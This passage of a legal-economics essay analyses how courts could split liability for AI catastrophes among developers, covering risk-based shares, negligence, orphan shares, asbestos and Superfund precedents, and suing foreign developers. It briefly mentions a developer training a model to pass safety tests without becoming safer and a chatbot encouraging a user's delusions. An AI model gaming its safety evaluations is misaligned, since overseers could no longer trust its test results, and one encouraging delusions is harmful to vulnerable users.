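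Now suppose nobody can tell whose model caused the loss, and the court makes each developer pay a third. Each owes $333 billion but has only $300 billion, so it pays $300 billion. A pays after every catastrophe, including those that B and C cause. The industry's total risk is 0.6%, so A's expected bill is 0.6% of $300 billion, or $1.8 billion. The precaution lowers the total risk to 0.5% and A's expected bill to $1.5 billion. A again saves only $300 million, so it doesn't take the precaution.

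The result changes if the court sets the shares by measured risk. With the precaution, A accounts for 0.1 of the remaining 0.5 percentage points of risk, so it owes 20% of the loss, or $200 billion, which it can pay. Its expected bill drops from $1.8 billion to $1 billion (0.5% of $200 billion). The precaution therefore saves A $800 million, so A takes it.

| Rule | A's expected bill without the precaution | A's expected bill with it | Saving |
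|---|---|---|---|
| The responsible developer pays in full | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| The responsible developer pays what it has | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Each developer pays a third, up to its assets | $1.8 billion | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| Each developer pays by measured risk, up to its assets | $1.8 billion | $1 billion | $800 million |

In the last row, $300 million of the saving comes from catastrophes becoming rarer. The other $500 million comes from A paying $100 billion less for each catastrophe that still happens. A would not get this reduction if its share were fixed.

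If three developers share the loss, victims can collect up to $900 billion instead of $300 billion. Sharing also lets A reduce its payment by becoming safer, whereas a developer that owes the whole $1 trillion for its own catastrophe loses everything it has, however much care it took.

A's limited assets still weaken its incentive to make small improvements. If A could cut its risk by 5% for $50 million, the expected loss would fall by $100 million. But A's share would drop only from 33.3% to 32.2%, which is still more than it can pay. A would refuse because its expected payments would fall by only $30 million, less than the measure costs. A has to cut its risk by about 14% before it pays any less after a catastrophe.

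### Why the shares have to follow risk

In *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, Shavell (1985) analysed a proportional liability rule for harms such as a lung cancer that might have come from medical X-rays, smoking or a chemical plant. Setting each developer's share of liability by its measured risk extends that rule to several developers.

*Causation in Tort Law* (Landes and Posner, 1983) gives causation even less importance. As *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) summarises the argument, the law should treat an injurer as the cause of a harm if, and only if, it could have prevented the harm more cheaply than anyone else. On this view, A should be charged even if nobody knows whose model caused a catastrophe, because A could have prevented $1 billion of expected harm for $500 million.

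Their view fits deterrence because a company chooses its precautions before anyone is hurt. Ben-Shahar illustrates the difference with *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. The speeding was a but-for cause, since a slower car would not have been there when the tree fell. But speeding does not make a tree more likely to fall on a streetcar, so liability for the accident would not have prevented similar ones. An AI developer that releases a dangerous model does raise the chance of a catastrophe, whether or not its model turns out to be the source.

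Ben-Shahar also explains why charging a company for too many accidents does less harm to its incentive to take care than charging it for too few. Suppose A had to pay the full $1 trillion after every catastrophe, whoever caused it, and could afford to. A's care depends on how much the precaution would reduce its expected bill. The bill would fall from $6 billion to $5 billion, and that $1 billion saving equals the expected harm the precaution would prevent, so A would have the right incentive to take it. But A's decision to stay in business depends on the whole bill, and $4 billion of the $6 billion would be for B's and C's catastrophes, so A might close a worthwhile business to avoid paying it.

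Market-share liability gives A too little reason to take care because A's share of sales does not fall when its model becomes safer. Even if every developer can pay in full, a company with a fixed share *s* saves only *s* × $1 billion from the precaution, and the others save the rest. A developer with 60% of the market would save $600 million and take the precaution. One with 5% would save only $50 million and would not take it, although its model might be just as dangerous. Economists call this a team production problem, because each member pays for its own effort but shares the results.

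Shares based on risk have the same weakness if testers miss too much of the improvement. Suppose A halves its true risk, but testers detect only half of the improvement and put its risk at 0.15%. A's share is then 27%, and it saves about $440 million, less than the precaution costs. Testers have to detect about 60% of the improvement for A to break even.

A developer could also train its model to pass the tests without making it safer. If A's true risk stayed at 0.2% but the testers measured 0.1%, A would owe $200 billion after each catastrophe. Its expected bill would fall from $1.8 billion to $1.2 billion, a saving of $600 million, compared with $800 million from a real improvement. If producing the false result cost less than $300 million, A would gain more from it than from the real improvement.

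### When the other developers become safer too

The saving of $800 million applies if B and C have not taken the precaution. If they have, A's share of the remaining risk is larger, and its liability exceeds its assets by more.

| Rivals that have already halved their risk | A's expected bill without the precaution | A's expected bill with it | A's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 billion | $1 billion | $800 million |
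| One | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Both | $1.2 billion | $900 million | $300 million |

The first developer takes the precaution, the second gains nothing either way, and the third refuses. If the third is A, it owes half of each loss without the precaution and a third with it. It cannot afford either share, so it pays $300 billion in both cases. If each developer had $500 billion, each would save the full $1 billion whatever the others did. Share-based liability therefore works best when many developers split the loss and each of them, including the most dangerous, can pay its share.

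### How competition for customers changes the result

If all three developers could pay in full, A would pay $1.5 billion a year for precaution and liability combined, while B and C would each owe $2 billion. A's care would therefore let it undercut them. If each developer has only $300 billion in assets, A loses this advantage, because its precaution also lowers B's and C's expected liability to $1.5 billion a year each, even though they pay nothing toward it.

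Basing liability shares on sales affects how much companies sell as well as how careful they are. *Compensation of third party victims, and liability sharing rules in oligopolistic markets* (Charreire and Langlais, 2017) compares equal shares with market shares in a model where each firm chooses its output and safety spending. In the model, the victims are not customers, safety is a fixed cost, and expected harm grows with the square of the industry's output.

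With three identical firms, each firm counts only a third of the benefit of its own safety spending, whether liability is divided equally or by market share. When it considers selling one more unit, it counts a third of the extra harm under equal shares but two-thirds under market shares, because the sale also increases its share of the liability. Firms therefore sell less under the market-share rule and, with less harm to prevent, also spend less on safety. Charreire and Langlais find that victims could be better or worse off overall, and that neither rule produces the best levels of both output and care.

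A larger problem arises if C is exempt or is a foreign company that the court cannot reach. Suppose liability makes A and B raise their prices and lose 30% of their business. If their combined risk falls in proportion, it drops by 0.12 percentage points, from 0.4% to 0.28%. But if two-thirds of the lost business goes to C, and C's model is equally dangerous per customer, C's risk rises by 0.08 points, and the industry's total risk falls only from 0.6% to 0.56%. If C's model is twice as dangerous per customer, C's risk rises by 0.16 points, and the total increases to 0.64%.

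Leakage undoes much less of the benefit of a precaution. Suppose A halves its risk, raises its prices to cover the cost and loses 5% of its customers to C. A's risk falls by slightly more than half and C's rises by 0.01 points, so the total drops from 0.6% to 0.505%, rather than to the 0.5% it would reach if no customers left. A legislature that cannot charge C should therefore worry more about driving A's customers away than about making A run more tests.

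Withdrawal is the extreme case. If A closes and its customers stop using AI, the total risk falls from 0.6% to 0.4%. If half of A's business goes to B and C, the total falls only to 0.5%, which is half the reduction. If an equally careful new developer takes all of A's business, the total stays at 0.6%. If the new developer has a 0.3% risk, the total rises to 0.7%.

The leakage matters less if the replacement is also liable, since it will enter only if the business is worth more than its expected liability. But a start-up with $10 billion in assets and the same 0.2% risk would expect to pay at most $60 million a year, compared with $1.8 billion for A. Liability without a minimum requirement for assets or insurance could replace large developers with small ones that have much less to lose.

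A's withdrawal can also be a loss to society. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer does not collect all the benefits of its model. An open-weight model might help some attackers but help network defenders more. Suppose A's model is worth $1.5 billion a year to A and $1 billion to others, and causes $2 billion of expected harm. Society gains $500 million from it, but under strict liability with full payment, A would lose $500 million and withdraw. Negligence liability would allow the release if a court found the benefits large enough to justify the risk.

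Even perfect liability for harm would leave developers under competitive pressure to release early. Friedman argues that the first company to sell a very capable model may win a large market share and easier access to capital. Suppose A's precaution delays its release, and B and C take $1 billion of its profits in the meantime. This raises the precaution's cost to A from $500 million to $1.5 billion, so A refuses it even if it would save the full $1 billion in liability. If all three developers took the precaution and accepted the same delay, none would lose business to the others, and each would gain $500 million. Charging each developer for its own harm does not produce that outcome, because each still does better by releasing early.

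### Whether rivals would monitor each other

Friedman expects shared exposure to solve this problem by giving developers a reason to watch one another and agree on safety measures. The strength of that reason depends on how the court sets the shares. If each developer pays a fixed third of the damages, up to the value of its assets, A's precaution lowers each developer's expected liability by $300 million. A then needs another $200 million to cover the precaution's cost. If B and C each contributed slightly more than $100 million, all three would come out ahead.

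If the shares follow risk exactly and everyone can pay in full, B and C save nothing when A halves its risk. B's share of each loss rises from a third to 40%, but catastrophes become rarer by just enough to keep B's expected bill at $2 billion. The rule that gives A the best incentive to improve its own model therefore gives B no incentive to help. This is a serious problem for the claim that one rule can both reward a developer for its own safety and make its rivals police it. Friedman's design partly does both, because rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money, but how well it rewards A's own care depends on whether his riskiness formula reflects the improvement.

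Rivals would still have a reason to check each other's test results if they could pay their shares in full. If A's risk were wrongly measured at half its true level, B's and C's shares would each rise to 40% without catastrophes becoming any less common. Each would expect to lose another $400 million a year, so each would gain from exposing A. But if B and C had only $300 billion each, they would already be paying everything they had. They would lose nothing by keeping quiet, and the victims would bear the cost of the false result.

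Guttel identifies a related problem, that one injurer may take excessive care and so increase what the others owe. Under the proposed "excessive-care defense", a strictly liable company that proved its rivals had taken excessive care would share liability with them as if they had taken the optimal amount. The defense would make little sense against a precaution like A's, which is worth twice its cost, but it might make sense against a developer that spent heavily on improvements to its test scores that did little to prevent a catastrophe.

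Monitoring becomes harder to organise as the number of developers grows. With ten developers paying equal shares, A's precaution would save each $100 million. A would need another $400 million from the others, so at least four of the nine would have to contribute, and each would prefer to leave it to the rest. They would also need to know that A could reduce its risk and had done so. A has good reason to keep that information from competitors, since the details of its safety tests may reveal how it built the model. An outside auditor could solve part of this problem by confirming the result without giving the other developers the details.

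Antitrust law limits what competing developers could agree to. Friedman thinks that genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive the rule of reason, under which an American court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. This seems right for a shared tool that detects dangerous behaviour, but more doubtful for an agreement to delay releases, which restricts what customers can buy. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger public safety. The exemption Friedman suggests to remove doubt may therefore be essential for the agreements that would do most to slow a race.

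An exemption that lets competitors discuss delays also gives them meetings they can use to protect their profits. B and C might also exaggerate the danger of A's next model to hold A back. A legislature could limit the exemption to published safety requirements that an independent body had approved, and exclude prices and customers from it.

### Negligence when developers cannot pay

The calculations so far assume strict liability. If victims can identify the source, the example supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence gives a developer a better incentive when a catastrophe would bankrupt it. If the court regards the precaution as reasonable care, A expects to pay 0.2% of $300 billion, or $600 million, without the precaution and nothing with it. The $600 million saving is enough to justify the precaution's $500 million cost, whereas under strict liability A saved only $300 million.

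The advantage depends on whether a jury will accept the precaution as reasonable care. If the probability of that is *q*, A expects to save $300 million + *q* × $300 million, so it takes the precaution only if *q* is at least two-thirds. A developer that expects juries to blame it for any catastrophe, whatever it did, will behave as it would under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a developer's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that better tests and safeguards would offer some protection against bankruptcy. The lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability, so lawyers and compliance staff may lose influence to businesspeople and programmers who pay less attention to such risks. This is plausible, but negligence also gives lawyers a reason to recommend whatever will look careful to a jury, which may not be what most reduces the risk.

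Combining negligence with share-based liability considerably strengthens the incentive to take care. Suppose all three developers are careless, nobody can identify the source of the harm, and each careless developer pays a third of the damages, up to its assets. Developer A then expects to pay $1.8 billion a year. If it meets the standard of care, it owes nothing, so even a fixed share no longer weakens its incentive.

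This saving is larger than the $1 billion of harm that A would prevent, so a mistaken standard could be expensive. If a court wrongly required a $1.5 billion precaution that prevented only $1 billion of harm, A would take it. A negligence rule also leaves victims without compensation if all three developers are careful and a catastrophe happens anyway.

A proportional rule could remove the excess by charging a careless company only for the harm its carelessness added. Ben-Shahar gives Kahan's example of a stadium owner who should build a ten-foot fence but builds a nine-foot one. The owner should pay for injuries from balls that cross between nine and ten feet up, but not for injuries from higher balls, which a ten-foot fence would not have stopped either.

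Nobody can tell whether due care would have prevented an AI catastrophe, as they can with the fence, but Stremitzer and Tabbach explain that holding a developer liable in proportion to the probability that its carelessness caused the harm has the same effect. If due care would have halved A's risk, there is a 50% chance that its carelessness caused the catastrophe, so it owes half of the $1 trillion. A 0.2% chance of owing $500 billion is an expected liability of $1 billion, which equals the expected harm that A's carelessness added. But A can pay only $300 billion, so its expected payment is still $600 million.

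Ramakrishnan is open to a limited form of strict liability for egregious malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's psychotic delusions, because it would compensate victims more reliably than negligence would and could encourage more care when the developer can pay. His argument for negligence is strongest for losses that exceed a company's assets.

Research that reduces only these losses is especially hard to reward through liability. Chen and Hua model AI products that can cause both ordinary accidents and rare harm too large for full liability to be practical. In their model, a well-designed liability rule gives companies the right incentive for research that reduces risk generally, but not for research aimed specifically at extreme risk, where regulation can work better. A's precaution falls into the latter category if it does nothing to prevent smaller accidents.

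### How liability can discourage looking for risks

A developer has to know about a danger before it can reduce it, but Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from finding out. A record of thorough testing may help a developer prove that it took care, but it may also help a plaintiff prove that the model was dangerous, that it caused the injury and that the developer knew of the risk. That knowledge can also expose the developer to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products face the same problem, but regulators often require them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI developers because they face no comparable requirements.

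Risk-based shares could make this worse. Suppose everyone, including A, believes A's risk is 0.1% when it is really 0.2%. A's share is 20%, so it pays $200 billion after each catastrophe. At the true total risk of 0.6%, A pays an average of $1.2 billion a year.

| What A does | Expected bill | Cost of the precaution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | $1.2 billion | $0 | $1.2 billion |
| Finds and discloses the risk but does not reduce it | $1.8 billion | $0 | $1.8 billion |
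| Finds the risk and halves it | $1 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion |

A does best by not looking for the problem, even though finding and fixing it would cost $500 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm. A would have a reason to reduce a danger the testers already knew about, but it has no reason to discover a new one.

Strict liability would only partly reduce this problem. Plaintiffs don't have to prove fault to be compensated, but evidence of bad conduct can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability gives a company a stronger reason to avoid creating evidence that its product causes harm, because that evidence becomes the main thing a plaintiff needs.

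A court or legislature could partly correct the incentive by assigning an untested model a high risk until the developer proved otherwise. If the default were 0.3% in the example, A's share would be 43%, and it would expect to pay $1.8 billion if it didn't look for the risk. Finding and halving the risk would then save A $300 million after the cost of the precaution. But the default works only for dangers that somebody has thought to test for. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation that would let officials or independent experts ensure that developers investigate properly before a release.

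### Evidence from other industries

Evidence on how companies respond to lawsuits suggests that they react to more than the size of the damages. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who reports that several empirical studies found the reputational harm from litigation to be a more effective deterrent than the money companies lose. Fitzpatrick cites a 1983 book on publicity and corporate offenders, and Ramakrishnan adds a 1993 study of the reputational penalty for corporate fraud. Ramakrishnan also cites Conor Dwyer Reynolds (2016), who found evidence that private lawsuits helped start car recalls by uncovering defects.

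These findings suggest that lawsuits can change conduct, but they do not apply easily to AI catastrophes. Customers and investors can abandon a company that cheated them, but the victims of a cyberattack were never the developer's customers, and its customers may not care much about a danger to other people. Recalls also work only when the manufacturer can repair the product or take it back, and no developer can recall every copy of an open-weight model.

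Share-based liability may lose some of liability's reputational effect. If a court holds five companies liable because it cannot identify which one caused the harm, customers don't know which to avoid. Shares based on measured risk would preserve more of this effect than market shares, which show only which company sold the most. If a company had 10% of the market but 40% of the liability, customers could see that it posed more risk than its sales would suggest.

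Plaintiffs who have a reason to prove fault can also draw attention to a company's safety decisions. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a family whose teenage son killed himself alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that it could launch a model before a Google release. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, and the family's claim is unproven. A share rule based on negligence, or on a jury's assessment of each company's conduct as in Wisconsin, would preserve plaintiffs' reason to prove fault. Under a strict rule based on sales, their lawyers would mostly have reason to examine the companies' accounts instead.

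## The shares of absent, insolvent and foreign developers

Every rule that divides a loss into shares must also specify who bears a share that nobody can collect. A developer may be bankrupt, dissolved, or in a country whose courts will not enforce an American judgment. The law can leave such a developer's orphan share with the victims, spread it among the defendants that can pay, or pass it to the state.

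Suppose four careless developers are responsible for a $1 billion loss. A's share is 40%, B's is 25%, C's is 20% and D's is 15%. C is bankrupt and has nothing left, and D is a foreign company that ignores the lawsuit.

| Who bears the orphan shares | A pays | B pays | The state pays | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victims | $400 million | $250 million | $0 | $350 million |
| The solvent defendants | $615 million | $385 million | $0 | $0 |
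| The state | $400 million | $250 million | $350 million | $0 |

In the second row, A and B split the missing $350 million in proportion to their own shares. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that American courts and statutes that reallocate a missing share usually do it this way. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), for example, a California court raised shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. If A and B split the missing amount equally, A would owe $575 million and B $425 million.

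Market-share liability is usually several, as Page notes, so the first row normally applies, as it did in *Brown* and *Hymowitz*. Friedman's residual liability is a version of the second row.

The choice also affects who will pursue D. If the victims bear the orphan shares, A owes $400 million whether or not D pays. If the solvent defendants bear them, A owes $615 million, but only $500 million if D can be made to pay, because only C's share is then missing. That gives A a good reason to help find D's money, and A may know D's customers and suppliers better than the victims do. A government that had to cover the orphan shares could go further and shut D out of its market, but its taxpayers would meanwhile be paying for a loss that four companies caused.

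### Asbestos and the insolvent employers

Britain applied the first two rules to the same disease within three months. Mesothelioma is a cancer, usually fatal, that can appear decades after a person inhales asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, let victims sue any employer that had carelessly exposed them, even though nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. The court did not decide how much each employer owed.

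The House of Lords' *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006) answered that question in three cases about workers who had died. One of Mr Barker's two careless employers was insolvent, and he had also exposed himself to asbestos while self-employed. Two insolvent employers accounted for 83.22% of Mr Patterson's exposure. The employers that Mr Murray's family could sue accounted for 42.5% of his exposure. The lower courts had held the solvent employers jointly and severally liable in all three cases.

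The judges, by four votes to one, limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. If the shares were proportional to the length of exposure and each claim was worth £100,000, the Patterson family would collect £16,780 and the Murray family £42,500.

Lord Hoffmann reasoned that *Fairchild* had made employers liable for creating a risk, which, unlike a death, can be divided. He compared this to a raffle, in which someone who buys a whole book of tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one. He thought joint liability was fair to a company that certainly caused the harm, but that it made a company that only may have caused it liable for the shares of everyone who had disappeared. He cited *Brown* and *Hymowitz* in support.

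Lord Rodger, dissenting, pointed out that the two rules lead to the same payments when every employer or its insurer is solvent, because an employer that pays more than its share can recover contributions from the rest. The dispute was therefore about insolvency. In ordinary cases, a defendant that is 5% to blame for an indivisible injury must already cover the shares of its insolvent co-defendants, and he saw no good reason for "throwing this lifeline to wrongdoers and their insurers" at the victims' expense.

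Rodger was right about what was at stake, but his own opinion suggests an advantage of several liability, which is that judges may be more willing to relax the proof of causation if each defendant's liability stays small. He would have rejected Mr Barker's claim if liability were joint, because joint liability would be too harsh on Corus when Barker alone was responsible for part of his exposure. He accepted the claim once the majority had limited Corus's liability to its own share.

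Parliament reversed the decision less than twelve weeks later. The Department for Constitutional Affairs' official notes to the *Compensation Act 2006* (2006) explain that *Barker* had put the risk of insolvency on victims, who would also have to trace every employer or bring several claims while seriously ill. Under section 3 of the Act, any employer liable for the mesothelioma owes the full damages and may then seek contributions from the others, normally in proportion to length of exposure. The Act also gave the Treasury power to let an employer reclaim money from a national compensation scheme when another employer and its insurer were both insolvent. It combined the second rule with some of the third. The *Mesothelioma Act 2014* (2014) later provided payments for victims who could not sue any employer or insurer.

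Full liability can be severe for a defendant that contributed little to the risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held an employer liable for all the damages, although it had increased the victim's asbestos exposure by only 18% over what she breathed in the general air. Under *Barker*, it would have owed about 15% of the damages.

*Barker* still governs lung cancer caused by asbestos. According to Hansard's *Asbestos-related Lung Cancer* (2026), the record of a House of Commons debate, James Heneghan's family received £61,100 of a claim worth £175,000 because they could not trace several of his employers or their insurers. Douglas McAllister, the MP who opened the debate, said that victims in 33 documented cases had lost just under £900,000 in total. The minister had no immediate plans to review the law but agreed to meet McAllister.

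That is an average of about £27,000 a case, which insurers can easily absorb. For AI losses of about that size, the British solution is attractive, since careless companies can bear C's and D's shares better than a victim can. After a $1 trillion catastrophe, however, covering the missing $350 billion could bankrupt the solvent developers too, as it could under Friedman's proposal, and only the state could make up the rest. Also, every employer that *Barker* covered had exposed the victim to asbestos, whereas a developer liable by market share may have had nothing to do with a particular attack.

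### How Superfund treats missing polluters

By default, American pollution law makes solvent parties pay for insolvent ones. The Superfund law of 1980, formally the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, imposes joint and several liability for cleaning up contamination that a court cannot divide among the parties. In an example from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), ten parties are liable for a site and one is insolvent. The insolvent party's share, called the orphan share, is a tenth of the cost, and EPA could charge it to the other nine.

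Since 1996 the agency has offered to bear part of such shares if the solvent parties agree to do the clean-up. Under EPA's *Interim guidance on orphan share compensation*, it does so by not charging them for some of its past spending and future supervision costs. A similar bargain could suit AI losses. If A and B agreed to compensate victims promptly, the government could take on part of C's and D's shares, which would give A and B a reason to settle instead of spending years disputing who owes what.

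A polluter can escape joint liability by proving a reasonable basis for separating its contribution. Guo (2010), in *Reasonable Bases for Apportioning Harm under CERCLA*, found that courts had rarely accepted such proof. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway Company v. United States* (2009) seemed to make this proof easier. A chemical distributor, since defunct, had contaminated its site in California, part of which it leased from two railroads. The trial judge worked out the railroads' share himself. Their parcel made up 19% of the site's area, the distributor had leased it for 45% of the time it operated there, and the parcel accounted for two of the three chemicals, or about 66% of the contamination. He multiplied these figures to get about 6%, then raised the result by half to allow for error.

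The Supreme Court accepted the resulting 9% and cleared Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals. As Goodwin points out in *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009), this left the government unable to recover a substantial orphan share. With the distributor gone and Shell cleared, that share was 91% of the cost.

An AI developer could base a similar calculation on how much its model was used, how long it was available and how it performed in safety tests. Superfund's approach is attractive here mainly because the defendant must supply the evidence. A developer would have to cover the other developers' shares too unless its records were good enough to limit its liability to its own. But if courts accept estimates as rough as the one in *Burlington Northern*, most solvent developers will limit their liability, and the victims or the state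 will bear the orphan shares.

### When jurors blame the AI system

If a jury assigns part of the blame to the AI system itself, that share will also go unpaid, because the system has no money and cannot be a defendant. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to this blame with 199 American mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data.

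The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system. They divided it again after learning that the system could not legally be at fault. Finally, they learned one of several sets of liability rules and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

Among the participants whose answers passed an attention check in both cases, 69 of 190 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. When they had to move this blame, they often gave some of it to the user or the victim. Three participants began with the same division for the leaked manuscript and ended with different ones:

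| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the loss is $100,000, liability is several and the user has no money, the victim collects $55,000 under the first revision and $30,000 under the third. Joint and several liability would let her collect $90,000 under the first and $75,000 under the third from the deployer. She would still collect $15,000 less under the third because the third participant raised the victim's share of the fault.

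The victim or the user received some of the system's share in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%). This figure is based on the assumption that the deployer should absorb all of that share. Many participants, like the second one above, scaled up everyone else's share. The victim or the user received more than scaling would have given them in only 26 of 95 responses (27%).

The researchers also saw little sign of jurors changing their findings to get round a rule they disliked, for example by raising a deployer's fault to the level at which it must pay everyone's share. After participants had learned of such a threshold, 10 of 258 responses crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not learned of it. Together, the rules raised the proportion of outcomes favourable to the victim by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

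Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable with little risk that jurors would invent fault to reach a rich company. The experiment only modestly supports this conclusion. For the rule that makes a defendant pay everything once its fault reaches 51%, the estimated effect was 6.8 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 14.9, so a sizeable effect remains possible. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%. The participants also decided without lawyers or group deliberation, and did not know who could afford to pay. Each case had a single deployer, so the experiment gives no evidence of how jurors would divide fault among rival developers.

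### Suing a developer abroad

Unlike bankrupt C, D may have plenty of money. To collect it, victims need a court with personal jurisdiction, meaning power over D. D must have deliberately dealt with the state where the victims sue, and their claim must arise from or relate to those dealings.

If D sells subscriptions in the state, victims have a strong argument that the state's courts have jurisdiction over it. In *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the US Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against Ford in the state where the accident happened because Ford sold the same model there, even though it had first sold the car involved in another state. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a state's courts can have jurisdiction over an online company that knowingly deals with people there, even if the company doesn't single out that state for special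 attention.

A developer that only publishes weights is harder to sue in a state's courts. It may have no accounts, payments or customers in the state, and may not know who downloaded the file. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let New Jersey courts hear a claim against a British manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there, because the company had not directed its sales at New Jersey. D could make a similar argument about its weights. Selling support or licences to American companies would weaken that argument.

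When nobody knows whose model caused the harm, victims also have trouble showing that their claim relates to D's dealings with the state. In a 1992 DES case, the federal judge Jack Weinstein kept a California manufacturer in a New York lawsuit because it had taken part in the national market, though it had not sold the drug in New York. The Supreme Court has since tightened the rules, so courts might reject this reasoning today. Congress could help by creating a federal claim, because federal courts can then sometimes count a foreign company's dealings with the whole country rather than just one state. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress has more freedom than the states to make foreign defendants answer in court.

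The victims must then serve D with the lawsuit. Under the Hague Service Convention, China objects to service by post and requires foreign plaintiffs to send the papers through its Ministry of Justice, which can take many months. If D has an American subsidiary that state law treats as its agent, the victims can deliver the papers to the subsidiary instead.

Sovereign immunity protects foreign governments and companies in which they directly own a majority. It would not protect D if D were privately owned. A state-owned developer would normally lose its immunity for commercial acts with a close enough connection to the United States, such as selling subscriptions there. A government laboratory that gave its weights away would have a stronger claim to immunity.

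Collecting the money is usually the hardest part. The United States has no treaty with China on enforcing judgments. A court in Wuhan did enforce a California judgment in 2017, but in an ordinary commercial dispute. Chinese courts may refuse to enforce a judgment that they consider harmful to the country's sovereignty, security or public interest, and they are unlikely to enforce one that would cripple a leading AI company.

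Courts in friendly countries can also refuse to enforce a judgment. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), about 200 asbestos victims had won a default judgment in Texas against Cape, an English company. England's Court of Appeal refused to enforce it because Cape had neither accepted the Texas court's jurisdiction nor been present in the United States. The court did not treat the presence of the subsidiary that marketed Cape's asbestos there as Cape's own.

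Victims do better when the foreign company wants to keep doing business in America. Thousands of American homeowners blamed Chinese-made drywall for giving off gases that corroded their wiring. When the manufacturer Taishan Gypsum stopped taking part in the litigation, a federal judge held it in contempt in 2014 and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it rejoined the case. Taishan eventually settled for $248 million, although the judge had dismissed its state-owned parent group because of sovereign immunity. A similar ban would put the same pressure on a developer with paying American customers, but much less on one that only publishes model weights.

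### Subsidiaries that hold the risk

Domestic developers can also create orphan shares. A company's owners are not normally liable for its debts, so a developer could place a dangerous model in a subsidiary with few assets. In the earlier example, a developer with $300 billion in assets saved $300 million a year by halving the risk of a catastrophe. If victims could collect only from a subsidiary with $5 billion in assets, the same reduction in risk would save $5 million a year.

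Courts tolerate much of this. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian sued a man who had split his taxi business into ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The New York Court of Appeals held that thin capital alone did not make the owner personally liable. The judges in *Adams* likewise thought that a group may arrange its companies so that future liabilities fall on one member instead of another.

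The strategy should work less well for a frontier developer that keeps control of the model. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a Superfund case, the US Supreme Court held that a parent is liable for its own part in running a subsidiary's polluting factory. A parent that trains the model, chooses its safeguards and decides when to release it could similarly be liable for its own negligence. The danger is greater if the parent sells or licenses a finished model to a thinly funded company and gives up control of it. A legislature could respond by assigning shares to whole corporate groups and making the parent guarantee its subsidiaries' shares, much as California's AI law counts affiliates' revenue. A buyer outside the group would still need its own assets or insurance.

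### Payment before access

A government can demand security before a developer enters its market. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 already requires large ships that use American ports, including oil tankers, to prove that they can pay for a spill up to a set limit, and victims can claim directly against the insurer or other guarantor. If D had to provide a $150 million bond before selling to Americans, victims could collect its whole share of the $1 billion loss without a judgment in its home country. The same requirement would deal with thinly funded subsidiaries and with part of C's share. It could not cover D's $150 billion share of a $1 trillion loss, because no insurer offers anything close to that amount.

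After a judgment, victims could also seize D's American bank accounts, trademarks and shares in subsidiaries. If an American cloud company sells access to D's model and owes D part of the proceeds, a court could order the company to pay that money to the victims instead. If D gives its weights away, the cloud company may owe D nothing.

The law could instead hold the cloud company liable. The EU's directive makes importers liable for defective products from manufacturers outside the EU. Wisconsin's 2011 act restricting risk-contribution liability also lets a victim hold the seller of a defective product liable if she could not enforce a judgment against the manufacturer. Under such a rule, a cloud company that hosts D's model would have a reason to test the model, require D to carry insurance or refuse to offer the model.

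This would probably work well for businesses that rent models from large cloud companies. It would also make hosted models more expensive than unlogged copies on people's own machines. A legislature might therefore reduce the liability of hosts that keep proper logs, to avoid pushing the riskiest users towards private copies.

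## Risk passed on through research, distillation and successor models

When victims cannot collect damages from the developer of a harmful model, they may be able to collect from another developer whose work it was built on. For example, if a foreign start-up copies an American company's model and the copy causes a disaster, the American company may be the only one with enough money to pay. Whether it should pay depends on how much of the risk came from its work and whether it could have avoided passing that risk on.

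### How danger passes from one model to another

Published research spreads most widely. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in a 2017 paper that any competitor could read. It is easy to prove that a developer used published research, because developers cite what they borrow and experts can recognise a design. But this hardly helps a court assign responsibility when every developer has built on the same research. A company that supplies ideas can still be sued. Hilbert (2026) notes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that Google stayed in the *Garcia* lawsuit because it had allegedly contributed the chatbot's underlying technology while knowing the risks, although it did not run the chatbot.

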